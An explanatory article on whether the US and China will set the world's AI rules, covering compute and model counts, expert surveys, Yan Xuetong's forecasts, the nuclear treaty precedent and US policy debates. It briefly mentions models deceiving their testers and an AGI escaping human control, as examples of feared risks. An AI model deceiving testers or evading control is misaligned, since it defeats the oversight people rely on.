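# A US-China dominated AI order: the scenario, its critics, and what it means for global AI governance

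## What the claim says, and the terms it uses

The two-power order is a scenario for the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in which the United States and China, jointly or as rivals, set most of the terms on which the world builds, uses and governs the technology. The reasoning is that companies in the two countries build most of the most capable AI systems and run most of the computers behind them. Hospitals, schools, armies and firms everywhere else will want those systems and will have to accept the suppliers' terms. The US and Chinese governments can shape those terms because they can license, subsidise or forbid what their companies sell. The rules that matter will therefore come from these two governments, and some 190 other states will adapt to them. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that this leaves those other states little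 say over how companies build and test AI or over who governs it.

### A description, a forecast and a claim about rules

Writers often treat three statements as one: that most frontier AI (the most capable current systems) comes from the United States and China, that this will last, and that the two countries will therefore set the rules. The first is a description, the second a forecast and the third a claim about governance, so each needs its own evidence.

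The description holds, though how well depends on what one counts. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, that "the AI world is currently bipolar." Counts of notable models support this. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The chapter's web page gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The figures come from a hand-picked database, so the proportions are more reliable than the totals.

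Computing power is less evenly distributed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI inputs, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates that the United States accounted for roughly 72 percent of the capacity added between 2022 and June 2026, China for 10 percent, and all other countries together for 18 percent. By that measure, China added less than those other countries combined, and the distribution looks more like one dominant country and a distant second than two equals.

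Experts disagree far more about the forecast. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a CFR survey of foreign policy experts, which received 362 responses between April and June 2026. About 46 percent expected the ability to build frontier AI to remain with two or three actors in 2035, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens. Only a tenth chose a position near the middle. Their companion piece, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, traces the split to a technical disagreement. One camp thinks better AI will keep requiring bigger models, more data and more chips, which only a few can afford. The other expects a breakthrough to make frontier systems small and cheap. The question is also ambiguous, since an "actor" might be a state or a company, and the United States alone already has more than three companies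 near the front. Of the respondents who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America, so the survey is a poor guide to what the rest of the world expects.

The claim about governance could fail even if the description and the forecast are both right. Chatham House, a British think tank, grants that the two countries have outsized influence over AI's development and regulation, but finds that their rivalry has brought talks on global governance to a standstill. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. The claim could also fail if, as Segal suggests, the companies set technical and safety standards before any government does. Even while talks are stalled, export licences and suppliers' contracts set rules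 for whoever has to sign them, and neither requires Washington and Beijing to agree.

### Why power does not settle the rules

Polarity is the number of states that hold far more power than the rest. One such state makes the world unipolar, two make it bipolar and several make it multipolar. Only these states count towards polarity, so a lesser power can acquire a decisive technology without changing it. *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (Al Majalla, 2026) notes that the world stayed bipolar even though Britain, France, China, India, Israel and South Africa all built nuclear weapons. By the same logic, one good French or Korean model would not end a bipolar distribution of AI power.

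Order means the rules, institutions and expectations that govern relations between states, and it is distinct from polarity. Yan Xuetong, who teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *A Counter-globalization Order with Historical Regression* that "polarity cannot predict the functionality of global order." He makes this point even though he forecasts that US-China bipolarity will consolidate over the coming decade.

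The Cold War supports Yan's view, because the rules changed greatly while the world stayed bipolar. From the late 1940s until 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union were far more powerful than any other state. In the 1950s they had almost no arms agreements. The main exception was the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept weapons off a continent that neither had armed. In 1963 they set up a hotline between their capitals and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the two had largely drafted between them, asked nearly every other state to forgo nuclear weapons. In 1972 they limited missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers.

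Someone who thinks power comes first could fairly reply that the gap between the two superpowers had closed in the meantime. The Soviet arsenal was a small fraction of the American one in the early 1950s and roughly its match by the early 1970s. In a summary of his forecast, which Jia introduced to English readers in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan similarly says that the risk of war fell once the two sides reached a relative strategic balance. So the distribution of power matters, but reaching a treaty also took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which frightened both governments, and satellites that let each side count the other's missiles.

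CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* makes the same separation in its questionnaire, which has one scale for how concentrated frontier capability will be in 2035 and another for how coherent its governance will be. Together, the two scales yield four possible worlds.

| | Coherent governance | Fragmented governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
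| **Diffused capability** | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

A two-power order could take either form in the top row. The respondents split almost evenly over capability, but more than 80 percent put the coherence of governance in the lower half of the scale.

### The joint version and the rival version

In the joint version of the scenario, the two powers agree on rules and spread them. Yan expects something like this by 2035, with Washington and Beijing negotiating AI norms between themselves and then promoting them worldwide, much as the superpowers did with nuclear non-proliferation. In the rival version, each power organises its own bloc around its own technology. American policy already leans towards this version. The Atlantic Council's *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* quotes the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 on the need to export the country's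 "full AI technology stack". Two new bodies also suggest a move towards rival blocs: the US-led supply-chain coalition Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026. However, Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, treats "two competing AI camps" as only one of several possible outcomes.

Suppose a third country, with 20 million people, wants a frontier model to read scans and draft patient records in its public hospitals. In the joint version, the US and China have agreed that any model this capable must pass a common set of safety tests, and that every buyer must keep logs and report serious failures within a few days. The country's health ministry can buy from an American or a Chinese company, but the conditions are the same. The ministry had no part in writing them, and if they suit its hospitals badly,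 it has no other supplier.

In the rival version, the ministry receives two offers. The American company has the better model, but its government will license the sale only if the hospitals keep patient data out of any data centre with Chinese equipment. The Chinese company offers a cheaper model, a loan to build a data centre with Chinese hardware, and engineers to run it. The ministry can bargain, since each side wants the contract. Once it signs, though, its records, staff training and next ten years of upgrades tie it to one supplier, and through that supplier to one bloc.

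*The Four GEO Scenarios* (2026), from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, explores a similar contrast for the whole world economy through a set of imagined futures for 2040. In "G2", the United States and China still compete, but they have signed an AI safety agreement and share some technology, though not the most advanced. In "G vs G", they coerce other states and split the world's payment systems in two. Countries that do business with both powers thrive under G2 and struggle under G vs G. But under G2, when a financial crisis strikes, the two powers decide which countries qualify for help from the International Monetary Fund. The researchers invented these futures to test strategies, and the scenarios are not evidence of which future is likelier.

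The two versions can also coexist. During the Cold War, the superpowers jointly policed the spread of nuclear weapons while each led its own military alliance. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree to prevent the use of AI to design biological weapons while still competing for hospital AI contracts.

### Terms for the technology

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. As the CFR questionnaire notes, this is a moving target, so a country that takes two years to reach today's frontier can still be two years behind. Some laws use a fixed threshold instead. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose base model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies that threshold and finds that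 France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere fall below it. The choice of definition affects the forecast because more countries will cross any fixed threshold as chips improve. A count based on such a threshold will show frontier AI spreading even if the same two countries keep the best systems.

Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is part of the AI stack, the layers on which AI depends: energy, minerals, chips, data centres, models and applications. The United States and China do not lead in every layer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

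An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, though some licences allow only research. The usual alternative is to use a model over the internet, on its developer's servers, as with 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. The difference matters to foreign users because a government can cut off their access to a model hosted this way. In June 2026, Al Majalla reports, the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. A government cannot switch off a downloaded copy in the same way, but it can block the release of the next version.

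Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, releasing six small models trained on the answers of its larger model, R1. Distillation lets followers catch up at a fraction of the original cost, but it requires a stronger model to learn from. Open-weight models and distillation both affect the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the premium is small, a country loses little by not having the best systems.

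### Terms for the other states

In this debate, a middle power is a state that has real capacity or leverage in AI but cannot match the United States or China. The term has no agreed definition. Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues include any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but still carries weight as a market, a regional example or a rule-maker, such as Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. According to Al Majalla, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle counts every middle-income country and every member of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, except the United States and China. That makes well over a hundred states. The claim that middle powers can build their own models may therefore be true of the states Segal names but absurd if applied to every state Coyle counts.

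Hedging means keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending entirely on either. Yan recalls that in the 2010s, many states looked to China for trade and to the United States for security. In AI, a hedging state might rent American models for its banks and run Chinese open-weight models in its schools.

Economists classify the benefits that states might share by whether the provider can exclude people and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A public good is available to everyone, with no way to exclude anyone, and use does not deplete it. A global public good meets these conditions across borders. One example is a published method for detecting when a model deceives its testers, which any laboratory can use without leaving less for others. Use does not deplete a club good either, but its members can exclude outsiders, as with a database of AI-assisted cyberattacks that only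 a coalition's governments can open. Compute is neither a public good nor a club good, because the owner of a data centre can refuse a customer and an hour of chip time that one hospital uses is unavailable to others.

### The three premises

Today's concentration of AI leads to an order set by two states only if three premises hold. The most capable AI must stay in the United States and China. Other states must be unable to avoid depending on it by using open-weight models, hedging, or controlling some layer of the AI stack. And the two powers must be able to turn their lead into rules that others follow. This third premise is much harder to meet in the joint version, where Washington and Beijing have to agree with each other, than in the rival version, where each only has to keep its own customers.

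## The case for an order set by the United States and China

Supporters of the scenario seldom lay it out as a formal argument. In their essays, the three premises take roughly this form:

1. Most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, and the scale it demands will keep it there.
2. Other states need frontier AI and cannot build it, so they must get it from one of the two.
3. Whoever supplies a technology, and can cause or prevent the gravest harms from it, sets the rules for its use.

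If all three are true, Washington and Beijing will set the rules for AI. *The AI Divide*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), opens with the sentence "The future of artificial intelligence will be controlled by the United States and China." In *The Two Empires of AI*, however, Tugendhat and Ahlberg write that the outcome is still open, but that "power is concentrating in these two poles."

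The premise about rules combines control of supply with power over harm. A supplier can attach conditions to a sale because it can refuse to sell. Power over harm comes from controlling the source of a danger. Suppose only American and Chinese laboratories can build a model that helps people design new pathogens. An agreement between those two governments would then cover nearly all of the danger, even without the other 190 or so. The rival version of the scenario needs only control of supply, but the joint version relies mostly on power over harm.

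### Why scale would keep capability in two countries

The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt tried to explain the concentration in an October 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which also appeared in Chinese as IPP评论's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). From the 1970s to the 2010s, they write, scarcity did not limit software as it does most industries, because a company could copy a program at almost no cost. They argue that AI has brought scarcity back. A model improves as its developer adds parameters, training data and compute, a pattern the industry calls scaling laws, so advances at the frontier take more energy, minerals, chips and capital. They conclude that a country below some minimum level of energy, capital and compute cannot compete at all.

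Winter-Levy and Leicht also describe a feedback loop in which compute lets a company train a better model, the better model attracts more users, and revenue from those users pays for more compute. A late starter has neither the users nor the revenue, so the gap widens with each cycle.

They support this by estimating that 70 percent of leading machine-learning researchers work in the two countries, which also hold 90 percent of the world's computing power and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined. The compute figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for May 2025, but other estimates are lower. Colin Kahl, who calls the present distribution an asymmetric bipolarity, writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 percent of AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. The rest of the world may therefore hold closer to a fifth than a tenth,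 which is still a small share spread over many countries. The two countries' share of researchers could also change, since it depends on where researchers choose to work.

These figures do not show that the concentration will last. Winter-Levy and Leicht concede that smaller, more efficient models could eventually lower the cost of entry, but they argue that each new generation of frontier systems has so far taken more computing power to run than the one before.

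### How access turns into dependence

Most countries use AI through products that foreign companies run on their own servers. Winter-Levy and Leicht think this makes AI a riskier import than oil or weapons. A government can stockpile oil to get through an embargo, but it can't stockpile a frontier model's answers, because every query needs a working connection to the supplier's computers. The US government can cut that connection with export controls or sanctions.

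They admit that a cut-off today would do limited damage, because few hospitals, power grids or armies depend on frontier AI, but they expect the stakes to rise as the technology spreads into essential services. They also note that both powers have used other kinds of dependence as leverage. China has restricted exports of rare earths to put pressure on its customers. The United States has used Europe's reliance on American protection to extract trade concessions and to press Denmark over Greenland, and in December 2025 it reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food safety standards. The essay appeared in February 2026, four months before the United States briefly banned foreign use of Anthropic's best models, the kind of interruption the essay had described.

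The obvious remedies have limits. A country can build data centres and run foreign models inside its borders, as proposed in the European Union, South Korea and Britain. But the models fall behind without updates from the supplier, and worn-out chips have to be replaced through supply chains that the United States controls. A country can also back its own developer, as France has done with Mistral and Canada with Cohere, but Winter-Levy and Leicht see no sign that either is closing the gap. Staying out of AI altogether isn't an option either, because a country's exporters would still face competitors who use AI and its banks would still face criminals who use it.

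That leaves three strategies, each with its own risk. Britain seems to be aligning with the United States, which secures access for as long as American goodwill lasts. Malaysia courts investment from both powers, which works only while their systems remain compatible and their markets stay open. France says it wants its own frontier capability, but it could spend heavily and still end up in an unprofitable second tier.

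The rest of the essay is less fatalistic than its first sentence. Winter-Levy and Leicht say that lasting marginalisation "is not inevitable", because some middle powers hold things the leaders need. Every advanced chip factory depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States cannot quickly build its own. South Korea and Japan are strong in robotics and advanced manufacturing, where the United States is weak. Above all, they write, the success of any strategy depends on how much better frontier systems are than the next-best alternatives. This gap is the frontier premium, and the premise about dependence holds only where it is large. If a free model that is a year old reads scans as well as the newest one, a hospital does not need the frontier, however few countries can reach it. But a year's delay could be ruinous for a bank defending itself against attackers who use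 the newest models. Dependence will probably vary by use, so a country may need the leaders for its cyber defences but not for its clinics.

It is also uncertain how long countries can put off a decision. Leicht warned in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that other countries may have little room to set their own course once the two powers settle on one. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) cites experts who believe the period of free choice may be ending, but it also describes governments that are still trying to benefit from both blocs.

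### Two empires and the cost of running them

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that dependence on this scale makes the two countries AI empires. They define an empire as a state whose authority extends over large territories and many peoples without their explicit consent. The United States already had imperial features in its alliance system and the dollar, as did China in its industrial dominance and its grip on infrastructure across Africa, Asia and Latin America. AI extends that power, and can do so without new alliances or threats because other states seek the technology.

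The essay compares this with Britain in the nineteenth century. Much of the territory Britain ruled had little economic value, and its power came more from controlling the routes and services that world trade had to use, including coaling stations, the Suez Canal, the Strait of Malacca, undersea telegraph cables and the City of London's sterling finance. Chips, minerals and models now play a similar part, and the powers at the centre can grant or cut off access to each. A government may run public services on a model it cannot inspect, and a company may build a product on an interface that the supplier can reprice or withdraw overnight. Many of the inputs come from the periphery, including minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and Indonesia and data labelling by workers in Kenya and the Philippines, who earn a few dollars an hour.

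China planned its AI empire, while the American one grew out of private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls. In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and called for Chinese applications to spread through the countries of the Belt and Road, Beijing's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing power grid and too few minerals of its own. China has ample electricity and manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips.

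The word "empire" may be too strong. A Kenyan ministry that subscribes to an American model has consented to the arrangement, even if its alternatives are poor, and Kenya keeps its own courts, taxes and army. The essay borrows the historian Geir Lundestad's phrase for the American-led order after 1945, an "empire of invitation", which suits a technology that customers ask to buy. But countries that join an order by choice can sometimes bargain over the terms, which an empire's subjects usually cannot do.

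The three authors doubt that either empire will last. In IPP评论's summary, a great power can manage two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare at home, but would struggle to manage all three. Britain is again the example. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so advanced that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending almost doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. After 1945, war debts and the new welfare state forced Britain to give up imperial assets. The authors see signs of a similar strain in the United States, where interest payments in 2024, at about $881 billion, exceeded defence spending of about $874 billion. They suggest that the outcome may depend on who can pay for the race rather than on who first builds artificial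 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

The economist Andrew Watt objects that this confuses money with real resources. A state that borrows in a currency it issues can always make the payments, so American debt requires prudent policy but is not a crushing burden. This weakens the comparison with Britain, which after 1945 owed dollars it could not print. The strain remains, though, because data centres compete with factories and homes for electricians, transformers and spare grid capacity, which Washington cannot create by issuing dollars. It is therefore more likely to appear as shortages and inflation than as bankruptcy.

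If the essay is right about cost, that supports the premise about scale today but undermines it over a longer period. The expense that keeps other countries out could also become more than one of the two leaders can afford. That might lead to a one-power order, in which most states would have even less choice of supplier.

### Yan Xuetong's route from rivalry to rules

A dominant supplier can gain influence over other countries' AI rules, but it does not automatically write them. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025), which urges Washington to promote AI exports, makes the modest claim that American technical standards in foreign systems would give the United States a "seat at the table" when other governments draft rules on privacy, data security and model safety.

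In his book *Inflection of History* and the January 2026 summary that Jia introduced, Yan explains more fully how the two powers might come to write rules together. He expects the gap between China and the United States to narrow by 2035, especially in military equipment, while both move further ahead of other countries in digital technology. Rivals of similar strength tend to respond to each other in kind, which makes each more predictable to the other and accidental war less likely. Both will also have reason to fear their own competition, because a cyberattack could escalate into fighting and AGI could act against human will, with consequences that Yan thinks may be as severe as a nuclear winter.

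From this, Yan concludes that the United States and China may agree on norms for developing and using AI and AGI. Following the non-proliferation model, they would settle most of the content in talks between themselves, and wider negotiations would play only "a complementary role". Yan writes "may" almost throughout, so this is a forecast of what is plausible. He also thinks military dialogue may remain limited to senior leaders, which fits poorly with this forecast because engineers and officials from both sides would need to settle definitions and tests for any rules about AI.

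His forecast for the other major powers looks more like two loose blocs:

| Expected position by 2035 | Countries | Yan's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Partners of China | Brazil, Russia | Brazil fears American cyber operations and will probably adopt Chinese technical standards; Russia has few other sources of digital technology |
| Fairly neutral | France, Germany | Both hedge between the two powers |
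| Closer to the United States | India, Japan, United Kingdom | Japan needs American military protection and will probably adopt American standards; all three grow less willing to help contain China |

Yan also expects allies to stop trusting that any American foreign policy will outlast a four-year presidential term. His predictions combine the two versions of the scenario, with joint norms for the gravest dangers and separate technical standards for ordinary business. At a press briefing in Beijing in June 2026, he said that AI is shifting the basis of relations between states from ideology towards technological capability, and that this could produce a new way of classifying states within ten years, according to the Chinese newspaper report *专家称AI正划定国际新秩序* (21世纪经济报道, 2026).

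Yan's past forecasts offer an unusual way to judge such claims. In 2013 he published *Inertia of History*, which made 298 predictions about the following decade, and in January 2024 he scored them. He reports in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong* that he could check 296 and counted 243.5 of them, or 82.3 percent, as correct. He gave himself half a point for predicting that China and the United States would have the most internet users, because China did but India overtook the United States.

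Few scholars of international relations publish their errors like this, but the percentage is hard to interpret because Yan graded his own predictions and gave easy and hard ones equal weight. He acknowledges that a forecast that merely follows a likely trend adds little. His errors are more informative than the score. He admits that national pride led him to overestimate China's growth. He also expected Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to seek better relations with a stronger China, but they became less cooperative. The mistakes are concentrated near the end of the decade, in 2022 and 2023, and many came from underestimating what individual leaders can do. He was better at predicting the relative strength of the major powers, which changes slowly.

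This record gives some support to his forecast that the two countries will stay ahead. It gives less support to his forecast about AI norms, which depends on leaders' decisions and concerns the end of the period. His prediction that America's Asian partners will lose interest in containing China also resembles the one that failed last time. In his review, he also wrote that the gap between the United States and China might widen. If it does, the stronger side will have less reason to accept limits.

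### Does the nuclear precedent fit?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was an exchange between unequal parties. It defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they were not diverting nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear power and were promised help in developing it, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

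Non-nuclear states had several reasons to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most had no prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. Sweden, which had spent years studying a weapon of its own, decided that it was safer without one. West Germany and Japan had American protection and came under American pressure to join, but did not ratify the treaty until 1975 and 1976. India refused to sign, arguing that the treaty discriminated between states, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. France and China stayed out until 1992.

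Other states had a small but real part in writing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the best precedent for a joint US-China order, because the United States and the Soviet Union needed their signatures. Ireland had campaigned for such an agreement at the United Nations since 1958. When Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts in August 1967, the commitment to disarm appeared only in the preamble. Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed for a binding article and got one, though they could not make the nuclear powers honour it quickly. They also obtained a limit of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty.

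Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is made mainly by private companies. Governments built the bombs, so a government that signed the treaty was mostly binding itself. According to Segal, the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. An American president who agreed to limits on AI would have to impose them on companies that have money, lawyers and allies in Congress. The president could do it, as the export restrictions on Anthropic showed, but a promise to Beijing would depend more on domestic law and politics than a promise about warheads did.

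AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and costly plants can make and which inspectors can weigh. A trained model is a set of files. Training a frontier model is somewhat like enriching uranium, because it needs a large data centre and inspectors could watch for it. But once someone has published or stolen the model's parameters, there is no plant to close or material to recover.

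AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its everyday uses. A country that gave up nuclear weapons lost nothing that its hospitals or schools relied on. Civilian nuclear power did overlap with weapons work, but inspectors could physically distinguish the two, since most reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent and bombs typically use about 90. The same AI model may help a chemist find a drug or help someone find a poison, depending on the request. General rules for AI would therefore affect ordinary medicine, teaching and business, and other governments would have far more reason to contest them than nuclear rules.

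The two powers' incentives also differ from those of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. Washington and Beijing want more countries to use their AI, and if dependence brings influence, each gains it with every sale. They could still share an interest in withholding the most dangerous systems. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt suggest limits on models that can carry out cyberattacks or design biological agents, with a threshold that a model must meet before release, though they expect verification to be difficult. Such a narrow rule would be much closer to the 1968 nuclear bargain than a general code for AI would be.

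Even that requires the United States and China to agree on what they fear. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) writes that they cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks, let alone on how to manage them, but he still thinks they can cooperate without trust or consensus. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement and thought only money and physical limits were restraining the race.

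Inspection may be the hardest part of the 1968 nuclear treaty to apply to AI. The treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons and exempts the states that have them, which made sense when the aim was to stop more states from acquiring the weapons. But Yan worries most about an AGI that escapes human control, and his account of who leads in AI implies that one would most likely appear in an American or Chinese laboratory. A treaty that copied the nuclear exemption would exempt those laboratories while requiring inspections in other countries.

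## How American scholars respond

Few scholars working in the United States dispute the figures Winter-Levy and Leicht use to predict a future controlled by two countries, but they disagree about what the figures imply. Some think Washington should prevent a second AI power from emerging, while others think it will have to accept one. Others think that counting the best models, or looking only at states, measures the wrong thing. A few object that focusing on two countries leaves out most of the world.

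### Keeping the United States ahead

Supporters of American primacy would see a two-power order as a policy failure. The US government shares their aim and titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

American scholars who favor export controls argue that the best AI chips are American designs, and that if Washington withholds them, Chinese developers will have less compute. Their models will then improve more slowly, and they will have less capacity to serve foreign customers. The United States first imposed broad controls in October 2022, and *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, stresses that these reached well beyond American territory. Some scholars would now go further than restricting chips. A commentary by Remler, Scanlon, Egan and Nie for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the government to "go on offense against China's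 AI developers" (CNAS, 2026).

Export controls may slow China, but they do not win customers, so supporters of primacy also want allies and developing countries to adopt American systems. The Carnegie Endowment strategy for AI exports adds that foreign sales help pay for research at home. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) report on data centres calls the American lead fragile. The biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2 percent of GDP, but grid capacity, permits and local opposition limit how much they can build. The report therefore recommends that democracies work together on the buildout.

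Supporters of primacy disagree about selling chips to China. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) calls this a bet that hardware sales will create loyalty to American software, and traces the idea to the contest over 5G phone networks. The bet looks weak, because a Chinese company can train a Chinese model on an American chip and sell it anywhere. But Hsu defends the decision in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*. He thinks that denying China individual chips matters less than it used to, and that data centres, power supply and speed of deployment will decide the next phase.

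The main objections to primacy depend on how decisive a lead in AI would be. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, think a lead would bring little. Knowledge of how to build AI leaks to rivals, and AI has few of the network effects that keep people on a social network because everyone else is there. The leader would gain a short head start but have weaker safety rules as a result. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* considers the opposite case, in which the United States nears an AI so capable that it could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent. Chinese planners would then have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, perhaps limited strikes or cyberattacks on American data centres.

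So a US lead might be too small to justify the race, or large enough to provoke an attack. Supporters of primacy could answer that the most likely outcome is between these extremes, and that a lead of a year or two would give the United States bargaining power and time to secure its own systems. They could add that China would not stop racing just because the United States did. These are reasonable arguments for staying ahead, but not for trying to end China's position as a leading AI power.

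### Contesting China's rules at the United Nations

Even a clear American lead in AI would not decide who writes the rules in countries that buy Chinese AI. Wong and Fedasiuk argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that Washington is giving up the contest over those rules by treating international bodies as an obstacle. Both are fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

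At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, only the United States pushed back. China backed a global framework and aligned itself with developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* notes that the AI Action Plan hardly mentions governance except to call for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of China's diplomacy adds that Washington has been withdrawing money from its own cyber diplomacy.

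Wong and Fedasiuk think this matters because China's rules reflect its politics. The rules cover the data a model may learn from, the content it may produce, and the registration and review a developer must complete before launch. A think tank under China's industry ministry has published a safety benchmark that tests, among other things, how models handle "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty and historical issues.

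These rules can spread through diplomacy, since Beijing's proposals to other governments echo its domestic language on sovereignty and "high-quality" data. They can also spread through regional agreements. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is translating its technical standards as a reference for Southeast Asia. Equipment is a third route. A ministry with Huawei machines in its data centre and Chinese consultants advising its staff may find it easiest to copy Chinese regulations. Chinese products already comply with such rules, so they sell more easily, and each sale makes the rules harder to drop.

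An American developer would then face a bad choice in each such market. It could build a separate version with filtered training data, though the market might be too small to repay the cost. It could stay out and leave the customers to Chinese competitors. Or it could comply and suppress answers about events that Beijing finds inconvenient. Google faced a similar problem in China, where it launched a censored search engine in 2006, withdrew in 2010, and dropped a plan to return after employees protested in 2018.

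Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to decide which rules it favours and then look for common ground with Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India. Their own account gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. If governments copy Chinese rules because Chinese equipment is cheap and Chinese advisers are available, a more active American delegation at the UN would change little, though cheaper American equipment and more American advisers might change more. Wong and Fedasiuk also concede that Americans have not agreed on what other countries should do with AI, and that China's diplomacy may be more performance than substance, although they think it still earns Beijing goodwill.

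One of their examples also counts against the two-power scenario. They note that Apple delayed several AI features in the European Union because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The EU has no developer that rivals the American or Chinese leaders, but it has hundreds of millions of customers Apple wants to keep. A large market can evidently make rules without leading in the technology, which weakens the premise that the technology's suppliers set the rules.

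### A lasting, lopsided rivalry

Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist and former senior Pentagon official, doubts that either country can win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he says the competition is splitting into separate contests over frontier models, computing infrastructure, the spread of technology and standards abroad, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl and Mitre made a similar point in July 2025 in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, where they counted at least five races.

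Kahl expects the United States to keep its lead in advanced AI services, where its advantage in compute matters most. He expects China to gain ground by selling slightly less advanced but cheaper technology and by building AI into machines and infrastructure. He already finds the difference between the best American and Chinese models marginal for many ordinary tasks, such as translating a document, writing routine code or answering customers. Buyers who need AI for such tasks can choose largely on price.

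The division could run through a single country rather than split the world into two blocs. A port might run Chinese cranes with Chinese software, while the bank that finances its trade rents an American model. American export licences would then affect the bank, and Chinese technical standards would affect the port. The country would depend on both governments, though neither would set the terms for the whole country.

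Kahl thinks the H200 decision makes this outcome more likely, because American chips ease China's shortage of compute and Chinese companies can use them to improve the cheap systems they sell abroad. The Asia Group's notes to a podcast interview, *Colin Kahl on The Myth of the AI Race*, refer to the risk of an American-enabled Chinese stack. Kahl advises preparing for a long competition while working with Beijing on the dangers both countries face. The analyst Scott Singer and the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, who have also written about cooperation between the two governments, share the aim of working together on those dangers.

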